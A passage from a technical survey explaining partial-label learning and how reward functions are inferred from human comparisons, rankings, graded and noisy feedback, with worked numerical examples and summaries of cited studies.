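If the loss on a label is instead one minus its probability, the average is 0.5 in all three cases. The set then no longer pulls the network towards an even split, and other examples can determine which label it favours. Lv and colleagues prove that averaging is robust with bounded losses like this one, under mild conditions on how far the true label dominates the distractors. In their experiments, averaging with a bounded loss often matched PRODEN, a leading identification method. Using a bounded loss for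 the first few passes through the data also improved the identification methods.

They also argue that averaging suits labels that vary, because it doesn't assume that each input has one true label. They are right about the assumption, but the averaging learner still failed with the hedging annotators described above.

### When the origin of a set can be ignored

Other consistency results allow labels to vary and make assumptions about how annotators produce their sets. In 2020, Feng and colleagues assumed that every set containing the true label is equally likely. If there are $K$ labels and the set of all labels is excluded, each such set has probability $1/(2^{K-1}-1)$.

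This makes proofs easier, but it doesn't resemble real annotation, because about half of all labels would be candidates for every example. A dataset of Yahoo News faces with 203 possible names would have about a hundred candidate names per face. *Amortized Variational Inference for Partial-Label Learning* (Fuchs and Klein, 2025) reports an actual average of 1.9.

Wu, Lv and Sugiyama (2021), in *Learning with Proper Partial Labels*, need much less. They call a problem *proper* if

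$$\Pr(s \mid x, y) = C(x, s) \quad \text{for every } y \in s$$

and zero for labels outside $s$. The probability of a set may depend on the input and on the set itself, but not on which of its members is true. Statisticians call this condition *coarsening at random*, a name that Heitjan and Rubin introduced in 1991.

Under coarsening at random, a learner that uses maximum likelihood can ignore how the sets came about. The probability of seeing the set $s$ is $C(x,s)$ times the total probability of the labels in $s$. The factor $C(x,s)$ is the same for every classifier under comparison (provided that it tells us nothing about which classifier is right), so the learner only has to put as much probability as possible inside each set. The labels that remain keep their proportions:

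$$\Pr(y \mid x, s) = \frac{\Pr(y \mid x)}{\sum_{k \in s} \Pr(k \mid x)}$$

Suppose coarsening at random holds, and good, fair and poor start at 60%, 30% and 10%. If the annotator gives the set {fair, good}, good rises to 67% and fair to 33%, because the set rules out poor and adds no other information. Coarsening at random is therefore the condition under which treating feedback as only a constraint loses no information.

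The condition fails when annotators hedge more about some labels than about others. Suppose a learner initially considers good twice as likely as fair, and annotators give {fair, good} every time the true label is fair but only 20% of the time when it is good. Seeing that set should raise the probability of fair to 71%, but a learner that uses the set only to rule out other labels will still consider good twice as likely as fair.

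Wu and colleagues turn the formula into a training method by weighting each candidate's loss by its probability given the set. These probabilities are unknown, so the method uses the network's current estimates, starting from equal weights. It begins as averaging and moves towards identification as the network's estimates become more confident.

Their convergence proof uses the true probabilities, though. Coarsening at random lets us ignore how the candidate sets were produced, but it doesn't guarantee that the sets are informative enough to learn those probabilities. If "fair" and "good" always appear together, for example, the condition holds, but a learner still can't tell the two labels apart from the data.

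### Sets made of confusable labels

The coarsening-at-random assumption allows candidate sets to depend on the input, and the sets people give do depend on it. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Instance Entanglement in Instance-Dependent Partial Label Learning* that an annotator is more likely to add "fox" to a photograph of a Spitz dog than to one of a corgi. They call two images *entangled* if the images look alike, belong to different classes and each have the other's true label as a candidate. For example, a photograph of a Spitz and one of an Arctic fox may both have the candidate set {dog, fox}.

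Entanglement undermines learning from neighbours. The exponential rate relied on an input's neighbours sharing its true label but having different distractors. The Spitz's neighbours now include foxes, which have the same candidate set as the Spitz. In a version of CIFAR-10 (a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes) that researchers use for such tests, about 97% of the cats and dogs have both "cat" and "dog" as candidates.

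Zhao and colleagues' method edits a copy of each image to match each of its candidate labels, so the Spitz gets a more doglike version and a more foxlike one. It then trains the network to represent all the doglike copies similarly. The method also makes more use of the labels that annotators left out. A corgi looks somewhat like a fox, and if "fox" isn't in its candidate set, the network is heavily penalised for predicting it. On CIFAR-10 the method reached 93.6% accuracy, compared with 90.9% for the best earlier method. On the most similar entangled pairs, the gap was wider, at 83.4% against 74.1%. The copies came from an outside image-editing model, which may have added information beyond the training data, but a version without that model still reached 92.7% overall.

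Fuchs and Klein use *variational inference*, in which a simpler probability distribution approximates one that is too hard to calculate. One network estimates, for each example, how likely each label is to be the true one. Another learns to reconstruct the input from a label, and labels that make reconstruction easier gain weight. An image that shows wings, for instance, is easier to reconstruct from "bird" than from "car".

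The method had the highest average accuracy on three of five real datasets and four of five artificial ones. On faces from *Lost* it scored 78.5%, compared with 74.2% for the best competing method. On the Yahoo News faces it scored 64.0%, below a competitor's 67.1%. A version that didn't model the inputs scored only 49.4% on the Yahoo News faces, so the reconstruction step matters. The method assumes that, once the true label is fixed, the candidate set doesn't depend on the input. In the artificial tests the sets partly do depend on the input, so the method evidently tolerates some violation of this assumption.

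Most evidence on confusable labels comes from artificial candidate sets. Researchers train a classifier on the true labels and then add the wrong labels it finds plausible, using a network's confusions as a substitute for people's. The details of the test can matter more than the method. *Diffusion Disambiguation Models for Partial Label Learning* (2025) reports 99.1% accuracy on a standard dataset of handwritten digits, using image features from a large pretrained model. Fuchs and Klein reached 80.8% on the same digits, the best result in their comparison. They used no pretrained features for the digits, and they made a few wrong labels much more common than the rest because they had seen this pattern in real annotations.

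### "Not this one"

A *complementary label* names one class that an input does not belong to. It rules out only that class, so every other label remains a candidate. With ten labels, if the annotator names a wrong one at random, each wrong label stays in the candidate set with probability 8/9. In Liu and Dietterich's theorem, this makes the factor for ambiguity about 12 times as large as with ordinary labels. With a hundred labels, the factor is about 137 times as large.

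Complementary labels can still replace ordinary ones if the annotator picks at random among the $K-1$ wrong labels. Add up the network's losses on all $K$ labels, and subtract $K-1$ times its loss on the label $\bar{y}$ that the annotator ruled out:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell(k) - (K-1)\,\ell(\bar{y})$$

On average, the subtracted part equals the total loss on all the wrong labels, leaving the loss on the true one. Suppose a network gives good, fair and poor the probabilities 60%, 30% and 10%. Its log losses are 0.51, 1.20 and 2.30, which add up to 4.02. If the true label is good, "not fair" gives an estimate of 1.61 and "not poor" gives −0.59. Their average is 0.51, the correct loss.

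The negative value causes trouble in training because a flexible network can keep lowering the estimate by giving almost no probability to the labels that annotators ruled out, without learning which label is right.

The estimate also depends on the annotator choosing a wrong label at random, but people may well prefer to name the most obviously wrong one. If annotators always said "not poor" about good answers, the estimate would be −0.59 every time.

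The designer can avoid relying on people's choices by choosing the question. Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Consistent Multiclass Learning from Random Label-Subset Membership Queries*, draw $m$ labels at random and ask whether the true one is among them. A "yes" gives a candidate set, and a "no" rules out all $m$ labels at once. If people answer correctly, coarsening at random holds by design. Where $\bar{\ell}$ is the network's mean loss over the $m$ labels in the question, its expected loss on the true labels is exactly

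$$m\,\mathbb{E}[\bar{\ell} \mid \text{yes}] - (m-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\bar{\ell} \mid \text{no}]$$

This estimate can also be negative in a finite sample. Su and colleagues correct it by setting negative values to zero or by taking the absolute value. In tests with simulated answers, these corrections could make learning substantially more robust where the raw estimate was unstable.

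## Comparisons as constraints on reward

A comparison, like a complementary label, rules out some reward functions. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, we can work out exactly which weights remain possible.

### Half of the weights at a time

Suppose each answer from a language model has one score for accuracy and one for clarity, and its reward is

$$r = w \cdot \varphi = w_1\varphi_1 + w_2\varphi_2$$

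where $\varphi$ holds the two scores and $w$ the two unknown weights. If a person prefers answer A to answer B, then

$$w \cdot \Delta \ge 0, \qquad \Delta = \varphi(A) - \varphi(B)$$

With two features, the weights that satisfy this inequality lie on one side of a straight line through zero. With three, they lie on one side of a plane. In general, they fill a *half-space*, which is half of all possible weights. The consistent set is the region where the half-spaces from all the comparisons overlap.

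Doubling both weights changes no ranking, so only their direction matters, and we can give it as an angle. At 0° only accuracy counts, at 45° both features count equally, and at 90° only clarity counts. Suppose the person makes four comparisons, and the first column gives the difference in accuracy and clarity between the answer they prefer and the other one:

| $\Delta$ | What the choice implies | Directions left |
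|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Accuracy does no harm | −90° to 90° |
| (0, 1) | Clarity does no harm | 0° to 90° |
| (1, −1) | One point of accuracy is worth at least one of clarity | 0° to 45° |
| (−1, 2) | Two points of clarity are worth at least one of accuracy | 26.6° to 45° |

After four choices, we know that a point of clarity is worth between half a point and a full point of accuracy.

The region cannot be drawn when there are more features, but a computer can search it using *linear programming*, a standard technique for maximising or minimising a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities. One run finds a member of the consistent set or proves that the set is empty. Two more runs find the smallest and largest differences in reward between two given answers across the set.

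Setting every weight to zero would satisfy all the inequalities, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues rule this out by requiring a small margin (0.0001). They also limit every weight to between −1 and 1.

This geometry depends on having the right features. If the person also cares about politeness and no feature measures it, there may be no weights consistent with their honest answers. Adding features makes that less likely, but it also makes it easier for some weights to fit the answers by chance. With a thousand features, a person could answer the first thousand comparisons by tossing a coin and some weights would still fit every answer, as long as no feature difference is a linear combination of the others. Large reward models learn their features along with their weights, so their consistent sets are no longer simple intersections of half-spaces.

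### Which reward a fit returns

As with the single rug comparison, a Bradley-Terry fit to these four comparisons has no finite solution. The weights (3, 2) satisfy all four with a log loss of 0.80, and scaling them to (30, 20) lowers the loss to 0.00009.

Although the size of the weights grows without limit, their direction settles down. Once the weights are large, a comparison with lead $m$ adds roughly $e^{-m}$ to the loss, so nearly all of the loss comes from the comparison with the smallest lead. The best direction is therefore the one whose smallest lead is as large as possible for weights of a given length. This is the *widest-margin* direction, which support vector machines (a classic method of classification) also look for. Here the smallest leads are on (1, −1) and (−1, 2), and increasing one reduces the other. They are equal when

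$$w_1 - w_2 = -w_1 + 2w_2$$

which gives the direction (3, 2), or 33.7°. The fit therefore values a point of clarity at two thirds of a point of accuracy, though the person's answers allow anything from a half to one.

In practice, designers limit the size of the weights or stop training early, and then the direction depends on the limit. These are the best Bradley-Terry fits to the four comparisons for different limits on the length of $w$:

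| Limit on length | Direction of the best fit |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.5° |
| 1 | 44.8° |
| 5 | 35.9° |
| 20 | 34.1° |
| none | tends to 33.7° |

With the tightest limit, the fit lies outside the consistent set. It gets the comparison (1, −1) slightly wrong because that allows larger leads on (0, 1) and (−1, 2). So a noisy fit can contradict some of a person's answers even when those answers are consistent with each other.

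The direction also depends on which pairs the designer happened to show. Suppose the last pair had differed by (−2, 4) instead of (−1, 2). The half-space is the same, so the consistent set doesn't change, but the limiting direction moves from 33.7° to 31.0°. The Bradley-Terry model does give a reason to choose the widest-margin reward. If people make fewer mistakes when the gap is large, then consistent answers suggest large gaps, and this reward makes the smallest gap as large as it can. But a designer who chose log loss because it is standard probably didn't mean to favor rewards with large gaps.

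Other losses don't have this bias. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) uses a smooth version of a score for how many comparisons a reward gets right. It proves that a reward minimises this loss if and only if it matches every comparison, given noise-free data and as the smoothing goes to zero. All directions strictly between 26.6° and 45° would then tie. The two ends are excluded because each gives equal reward to a pair in which the person preferred one option.

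Linear programming also involves an arbitrary choice. Solvers usually return a corner of the permitted region, and which corner depends on the solver. With the margin and limits that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use, the corners in this example lie at almost exactly 26.6°, 33.7° and 45°. Treating comparisons as constraints avoids an unstated choice only if the designer keeps the whole set of permitted rewards, or at least checks how wide it is.

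The width of the consistent set matters for new questions, such as whether the person would give up three points of accuracy for four of clarity. The directions in the set below 36.9° imply no and those above it imply yes, so the set doesn't determine the answer. Yet the Bradley-Terry fit with a limit of 20 gives "no" a probability of 99.3%.

### Asking where the remaining rewards disagree

That open question is a good one to ask next because either answer would narrow the remaining 18.4°, to 10.3° if the answer is no and 8.1° if it is yes. By contrast, under every remaining reward, gaining two points of accuracy is worth losing one of clarity, so asking about that trade would teach the learner nothing.

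*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027) measures in bits how much a comparison narrows the set of possible weights. A comparison that leaves half of the set provides one bit, and one that leaves a quarter provides two. If all directions start out equally likely, the first three comparisons in the example provide exactly one bit each and the last provides 1.3. Bits add up over a series of comparisons, and the number needed to determine the weights grows in proportion to the number of features.

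A learner that chooses its own questions can't expect more than one bit from each, because it doesn't know the answer in advance. A question that splits the possibilities unevenly gives more than one bit if the unlikely answer comes up, but less than one on average. A teacher who knows the answers can do better by choosing which pairs to show. In the example, (1, −1) and (−1, 2) together imply the other two comparisons, so a teacher could skip those. Showing (−1, 2) right after (1, −1) narrows the range of possible reward directions from 180° to 18.4°, which gives 3.3 bits. A learner considering the same question at that point would expect only about half a bit.

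In Mirenzi and Admoni's simulations, a teacher who knew exactly what the learner had learned needed about half as many rounds as a learner choosing its own questions. The advantage shrank when four teachers took turns without seeing each other's lessons, because they spent rounds on weights that the learner had already ruled out.

Instead of choosing the question that halves the set, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues score each disputed pair by the gap between its smallest and largest lead. If each weight in the example lies between −1 and 1, the pair (−3, 4) scores about 2. The pair (−10, 11) scores about 5.5, although it divides the remaining directions very unevenly, into 15.7° and 2.7°. Their score favours pairs on which a mistake would lose a lot of reward, which a designer may want, but it doesn't shrink the set fastest.

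Noise also affects which question is best to ask, because people answer close comparisons unreliably. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, keep a probability distribution over the weights and choose the question whose answer should reduce their uncertainty most. The best questions are ones where each plausible reward predicts an answer confidently but different rewards predict different answers. An earlier method chose questions based only on how much of the distribution an answer would remove, which can produce useless questions when the method models answers as noisy. If the two options are identical, each answer has probability one half under every reward, so either answer appears to remove half of the distribution.

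To speed up the calculation, Biyik and colleagues replace the Bradley-Terry probability with

$$\min\big(1,\ \exp(w \cdot \Delta)\big)$$

Weights that put the chosen option ahead by any margin keep all their plausibility, while weights that put it one point behind keep 37%. The constraint is a half-space with a soft edge, and unlike the log loss, it does not favor wide margins.

They also consider a learner that asks several questions at once, for example because several people are answering in parallel. The most informative questions at any moment tend to be nearly identical. In the example, they would all be about whether a point of clarity is worth about 0.7 points of accuracy, so one answer would make most of the other questions redundant. Their method therefore picks informative questions that differ from each other.

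### The two readings in one experiment

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested a linear program and a Bradley-Terry fit on three simulated tasks: setting pandemic lockdown rules, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and controlling a fleet of self-driving cars. Each task has two hidden reward functions for the learner to recover. One of the insulin rewards, for instance, is mostly about health, and the other includes the cost of treatment.

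Two language models first discuss the task and write a small set of features, with a plausible range for each. In the lockdown task, these might include the share of people who are critically ill and the strictness of the rules. The program then makes up outcomes by drawing a value for each feature from its range, and requests comparisons between them. The two outcomes in a pair differ in at most two features, which should make them easier to judge. No policy has to run in the real environment or a simulator to produce the outcomes, though some of them may be physically impossible.

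The measure of success is the rank correlation between two rankings of 500 simulated runs, one by the learned reward and one by the hidden reward. It is 1 if the rankings agree completely, 0 if they agree on half of the pairs of runs, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

The linear program learned from 1,000 error-free comparisons. The Bradley-Terry fit learned from 2,000 comparisons with random errors, set so that about one answer in ten would contradict the hidden reward. When the hidden reward was the average speed of traffic, both methods reached a correlation of 0.90, meaning they ordered about 95% of pairs correctly. Bradley-Terry reached correlations of 0.73 and 0.94 on the two lockdown rewards, and 0.74 and 0.71 on the two insulin rewards.

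The experiment doesn't show which method copes better with real people, because each method received the kind of answers it assumes. The answers came from a stand-in reward, with no people involved. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had fitted this stand-in to the hidden reward's ranking of the same 500 runs they used for testing, so the scores may be somewhat inflated. They also measured rank correlation instead of regret, because training a policy on these tasks takes a lot of computation.

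Drawing the imagined outcomes from the simulator's raw variables instead of the designed features lowered the insulin correlations from 0.74 to 0.44 and from 0.71 to 0.07. Many of the raw variables are irrelevant to the objective, but the remaining rewards give them different weights, so the program uses its questions on them.

In a second test, a language model read a description of the goals that a careful person could have written, then answered the comparisons. The baseline was a reward function that a language model wrote directly from the same description. Compared with this baseline, using comparisons raised the correlation from 0.27 to 0.85 on one insulin reward and from 0.79 to 0.89 on the other, but lowered it from 0.27 to about zero on one of the traffic rewards. Even a model that answers comparisons sensibly may be unable to choose the right weights, much as people are.

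### Ties and graded answers

Many labelling tools also let the person call a tie instead of choosing one option. The linear program of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues turns a tie into an equation, $w \cdot \Delta = 0$, which is a far stronger constraint than a preference. If the person in the example calls a tie between two answers that differ by (−2, 3), the range from 26.6° to 45° narrows to one direction, 33.7°. A second tie on a different trade-off would leave no weights except zero.

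When people call two answers equal, they usually mean that the difference is too small to notice. A safer constraint than equal rewards is that the difference in reward lies between $-t$ and $t$ for some threshold $t$. The threshold can be one more unknown in the linear program.

Grades such as "slightly better" and "much better" allow the same treatment. Suppose the person calls the preferred answer slightly better for (1, −1) and much better for (−1, 2). If they use the words consistently, the lead on (−1, 2) is at least as large as the lead on (1, −1), so

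$$-w_1 + 2w_2 \ge w_1 - w_2$$

This narrows the range to between 33.7° and 45°. The widest-margin fit had made the two leads equal. Comparing grades from different people is riskier, since one person may say "slightly" where another would say "much".

According to Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, the team behind Meta's Llama 3 collected four grades of preference, then merged the top two and discarded the rest. Liu and colleagues instead turn each answer into a number $Z$ between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for a tie and 0.75 for "slightly better", and minimise

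$$-Z\log P(A \succ B) - (1-Z)\log P(B \succ A)$$

where $P$ is the Bradley-Terry probability. For a single comparison, "slightly better" is best fitted by a lead of 1.1 points and a tie by no lead at all. Only a plain "better" still pulls the lead towards infinity.

Their method allows individual grades to be wrong, but it assumes that the average grade equals the share of the population that prefers A. If 80% prefer A, then 60% of labellers might answer "better" and 40% "tie", which averages 0.8. The assumption fails if cautious labellers call a tie whenever they expect some disagreement, because the average is then 0.5. Liu and colleagues suggest telling labellers that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the answer. That makes the number meaningful, but it also changes the question from what labellers prefer to what they think other people prefer.

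In experiments, finer grades produced more accurate reward models, both on data like the training data and on data from other sources. Including some ties also helped, even with the total number of examples held fixed.

### Rankings with gaps

If a person ranks only three of ten dishes, *Superset Learning Based on Generalized Loss Minimization* (Hüllermeier and Cheng, 2015) treats this incomplete ranking as the set of all full rankings that keep those three dishes in order. That set contains 604,800 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings. The dish ranked second of the three could be anywhere from second to ninth in the full ranking.

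How much the answer rules out depends on the question. If the person was asked for their three favourite dishes in order, the other seven must all rank lower, which leaves only 5,040 possible full rankings. This answer gives nine independent comparisons of reward, while a ranking of three arbitrary dishes gives two.

Hüllermeier and Cheng predict a person's full ranking from those of similar people. For each dish and each possible position, they measure how far the position lies outside the range that each similar person's ranking allows for that dish, and add up these distances. They then give every dish a different position so that the total over all dishes is as small as possible. This is the optimistic superset loss again, since a position within the range adds nothing to the total.

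The baseline is maximum likelihood under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to whole rankings. This baseline adds up the probabilities of all the full rankings that remain possible, instead of picking the most favourable one. One dataset has 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, and another has 404 students' rankings of five personal goals. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and true rankings, before and after deleting 70% of the items at random.

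| Data | Method | Complete rankings | 70% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Optimistic loss | 0.323 | 0.277 |
| Sushi | Plackett-Luce | 0.321 | 0.203 |
| Student goals | Optimistic loss | 0.641 | 0.626 |
| Student goals | Plackett-Luce | 0.386 | 0.274 |

The constraint method lost less accuracy on both datasets. But random deletion satisfies coarsening at random, so maximum likelihood should lose only the accuracy that missing data makes unavoidable, if its model of the rankings is right and it has enough data. Its larger losses probably come from the Plackett-Luce model or from having too few similar people to learn from. On the student data, maximum likelihood was already much less accurate with complete rankings. When Hüllermeier and Cheng kept only each person's top choices, the gap on the sushi data with 70% missing shrank to 0.316 versus 0.303.

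### Raters who accept several answers

A rater may think that both "yes" and "no" are reasonable answers to whether a sarcastic comment is toxic, but most rating tools make them pick one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares this *forced choice* with a *response set*, in which the rater marks every answer they consider reasonable. A response set is ontic, since all its members can be right.

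A forced choice doesn't reveal a rater's response set, which is all the answers the rater finds reasonable. Suppose raters are asked whether a comment is toxic, and 60% answer "yes" and 40% answer "no". If none of the raters who answered "no" also find "yes" reasonable, then 60% of all raters find "yes" reasonable. If three in ten of them do, the figure is 72%. A platform that removes comments when at least 70% of raters find "yes" reasonable would keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the second, even though the forced choices are the same. Guerdan and colleagues prove that infinitely many distributions of response sets fit the same forced choices unless the task tells raters exactly what to do when several answers seem reasonable.

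One study examined how to choose a language model to replace human raters. The usual method picks the model that agrees most often with people's forced choices. Across 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, this sometimes selected a model that performed up to 31% worse than the one selected using response sets, which include every answer a rater considers acceptable. The models differed widely in how they settled borderline cases. When a model judged that a text was not fluent, the chance that it would also accept the opposite answer ranged from about 10% to 53%, depending on the model.

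The human response sets in these experiments were hypothetical. Guerdan and colleagues had only people's forced choices, so they tried a range of assumptions about which other answers those people would have accepted. The size of the problem with real raters is therefore uncertain, but fixing it seems to require little extra data. In the same simulations, collecting both forced choices and response sets for 100 items was enough to choose models almost as well as with full knowledge of how people turn response sets into forced choices.

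The distinction also matters for comparisons, because a rater who could defend either verdict hasn't called a tie. For the earlier pair that differs by (−2, 3), a true tie leaves only the direction 33.7°, while "either could be better" leaves the full range from 26.6° to 45°. If the tool forces a choice, the rater's answer is effectively random, but a learner that treats it as a strict constraint will discard every direction on one side of 33.7°.

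## What a model of human error adds and assumes

A rater who could defend either of two answers will sometimes pick one and sometimes the other. If people choose more consistently when one option is much better, then how often they pick it shows how much better it is. This is the best argument for treating judgments as noisy measurements, because a perfectly consistent person would pick the same option every time, whether it was slightly better or much better.

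### Reading strength from frequency

Suppose a language model can give three answers to a question, and people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 95% of the time. Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the differences in reward gives

$$r(A)-r(B)=\log\frac{0.73}{0.27}\approx 1.0, \qquad r(B)-r(C)=\log\frac{0.95}{0.05}\approx 2.9$$

A developer must now choose between an old model that always answers B and a new one that answers A half the time and C the other half. If we set B's reward to zero, the new model's expected reward is $(1.0-2.9)/2$, or about −1, so the developer should keep the old model. The new model would have to answer A about 75% of the time to break even.

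If people never made mistakes, they would always choose A over B and B over C, and the developer would learn only the order. Rewards of 1, 0 and −2.9 for A, B and C fit that order, but so do rewards of 2.9, 0 and −1, under which the new model is better.

Training a language model involves many such gambles, because a change that improves some answers can make others worse. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) tracked 100 held-out examples during direct preference optimisation. The overall loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss. They also prove that no algorithm can always select the best available model if it learns only which of two responses is better.

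In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show that noise in human choices can add information about the reward. If people make unlimited comparisons between all possible stretches of behaviour, and their errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the choice rates determine the reward of every event that can happen. Error-free comparisons of the same stretches leave more reward functions possible. Skalse and colleagues stress that the first result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

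The developer could also learn strengths by asking people whether they prefer B for certain or a coin toss between A and C. Choosing B gives the strict constraint $r(B) \ge \tfrac12(r(A)+r(C))$. If people answered without error, the developer could change the odds after each answer and find the break-even point to within about three percentage points in five questions. Known features also let strict comparisons set limits on strengths, as in the example with accuracy and clarity. Choice rates matter most when the developer has neither suitable features nor answers about gambles.

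### From soft evidence to strict constraints

An example shows how the noise model turns into a strict constraint as the reliability parameter $\beta$ grows. Suppose a learner considers three rewards equally likely. The first puts A ahead by 1 point, the second puts A ahead by 0.1, and the third puts A behind by 0.5. The person then chooses A. Multiplying each reward's starting probability by the probability it gives to that choice, and rescaling, gives these beliefs:

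| $\beta$ | A ahead by 1 | A ahead by 0.1 | A behind by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 32% | 23% |
| 5 | 59% | 37% | 4% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

At first, a larger $\beta$ favours the reward that scores A far above B. As $\beta$ grows further and errors vanish, that advantage disappears and only the constraint $r(A)\ge r(B)$ remains. The limit differs from the constraint only for ties, because a reward that scores A and B equally still gives the choice a probability of one half. All other choice rates become 0% or 100%, so the learner can no longer use them to infer the size of the gap between two rewards.

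Like Bayesian methods, the learner in the table uses soft evidence but keeps every reward, which avoids some of the overconfidence of a single fit. The person's four answers didn't settle the trade between accuracy and clarity, but the best Bradley-Terry fit with weights of length 20 gave "no" a probability of 99.3%. A Bayesian learner with the same noise model and weight length, starting with all directions equally likely, gives "no" about 56%, so the false certainty came from keeping only one reward.

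A Bayesian learner still needs a starting belief and a model of human error. If that model is wrong, the learner can become confident in the wrong rewards.

### What the inference assumes

To get from the two choice rates to the advice to keep the old model, the developer has to accept five premises:

1. The choice rates are accurate.
2. Answers vary because people make errors about one shared reward.
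3. The error rate depends only on the gap in reward.
4. The logistic curve correctly links gaps to error rates.
5. The average of this reward is the right guide to gambles.

Accurate rates are hard to estimate. Even with 100 answers per pair, the 95% confidence intervals for the gaps run from roughly 0.55 to 1.4 and from 2.0 to 3.8. Whitfill and Slocum point out that real datasets usually have only one comparison per pair. A reward model therefore has to combine evidence from similar pairs, and the rates it estimates depend on which pairs it treats as similar.

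The assumption of a shared reward fails when people want different things. If 73% of people always prefer A and 27% always prefer B, the rate at which people choose A reflects how many are on each side, not how much they care. If B's supporters care ten times as much, B has the higher average reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that with two or more types of user, no learner can recover the ranking by average reward from choices alone. The learner also needs some information about who gave which answer.

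The exact curve matters less when choice rates are moderate than when choices are nearly unanimous. If errors follow a normal distribution, the gap between B and C is 2.7 times the gap between A and B, compared with 3.0 times under a logistic distribution, and the advice stays the same. If people had chosen B over C 99.9% of the time, the ratio would be 5.0 under the normal curve and 6.9 under the logistic.

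The last premise links errors to stakes, and the developer can test it by asking some people about the gamble itself.

### Options that are merely easier to compare

The premise that errors depend only on reward is the most doubtful of the five. Whitfill and Slocum note that nearly everyone would prefer a text without an obvious spelling mistake to the same text with it, and accurate health information to dangerous advice. The choice rates are about the same, although the choice about health matters far more.

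*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) uses phone plans to show why some comparisons are harder than others. One plan costs $10.95 a month plus $4.45 per gigabyte. A second costs $11 plus $3.45, and a third costs $32 plus $1.60. Someone who uses 11.35 gigabytes a month would save about $11 by switching from the first plan to either of the others. The second plan is obviously better than the first unless one uses almost no data, but seeing that the third is better takes some arithmetic. People would probably make more mistakes when comparing the first plan with the third, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to their choices would wrongly assign the third plan a lower value than the second.

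In Shubatt and Yang's model, choice rates depend on the gap in value between the options divided by how dissimilar they are. Their experiments covered goods with several attributes, lotteries and delayed payments. People who faced the same problem twice were 15 percentage points more likely to change their answer when the trade-offs were hardest than when they were easiest. Neither closeness in value nor differences between people fully explained this.

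Suppose C is B with some spelling mistakes, while A takes a different approach to the question. If this makes B and C four times as easy to compare as A and B, then on the same scale the 95% rate implies a gap of only 0.74 between B and C. The coin toss between A and C now has an expected reward about 0.13 higher than B's, so the developer should switch to the new model, even though the order of the answers hasn't changed.

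Asking people to compare A with C can expose this error. Bradley-Terry adds the two gaps and predicts that people will choose A 98% of the time. If dissimilarity behaves like a distance, so that no side of a triangle is longer than the other two together, the model with the fourfold difference predicts between 80% and 91%. A smaller difference might not show up in this test. If B and C are only twice as easy to compare, people could still choose A 98% of the time, although the true gap between B and C is 1.5, not 2.9.

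*Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) describes an even looser class of models in which ease of comparison need not behave like a distance. A and C could then be arbitrarily hard to compare even if the other two pairs were easy. The third comparison would therefore reveal much less.

Researchers have also tried to measure strength and ease separately. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) does so by comparing choice rates before and after people deliberate. Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, and collected answers for over 25,000 pairs. This took about 6% to 10% longer per example than a plain choice. A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices with Bradley-Terry, which suggests that the amounts contain information about strength. But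 the payments were hypothetical, and the model trained on amounts had an advantage because the test was to predict amounts.

### Choices from options nobody listed

A comparison shows the person both options. For other kinds of feedback, the designer has to work out what the person was choosing between. Jeon and colleagues' general account, *reward-rational choice*, needs a set of options and a *grounding function*, which translates each option into robot behaviour so that the learner can calculate its reward.

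| Feedback | What the person could have done | What each option means for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Switching the robot off | Switch it off or let it run | Stay still from now on, or finish the planned path |
| "Do not go over the water" | Say any of a range of sentences | Take any path that fits the sentence, each with equal probability |
| Pushing the robot's arm | Push it by any amount in any direction | Bend the planned path smoothly towards the push |
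| Leaving shoes lined up at the door | Leave the room in any other state | Act as the person must have acted to produce that state |

If an option $c$ could lead to several paths, its reward $r(c)$ is the average of their rewards. The probability of choosing it is proportional to $\exp(\beta\, r(c))$, as before.

Jeon and colleagues give a reason for this formula. Suppose we know only that a person's choices come, on average, within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward. The formula gives the probability distribution with the most entropy among those consistent with this, so it assumes the least beyond what we know. A larger $\varepsilon$ corresponds to a smaller $\beta$. This argument makes the formula a reasonable default, but it isn't evidence that people's errors follow it.

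The inferred strength of a preference also depends on how many options the designer lists. If a person picks a path 73% of the time and had one alternative, the path's inferred reward is 1.0 point higher than the alternative's. If there were ten equally good alternatives, it is 3.3 points higher than each of theirs. Strict constraints avoid this problem because ten equally good alternatives give the same constraint as one, though a wrong list can still mislead a strict learner.

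### What people judge when they compare behaviour

Another question is whether people comparing short clips of behaviour consider what would happen next. Most researchers assumed that people judge a clip by its *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, challenged this with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher partial return because only the scrape has reduced the reward so far, but most people would probably prefer the second.

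They proposed that people judge a clip by how far its decisions fall short of the best possible ones. They call this the clip's regret. When actions have predictable results, it is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\Big(\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

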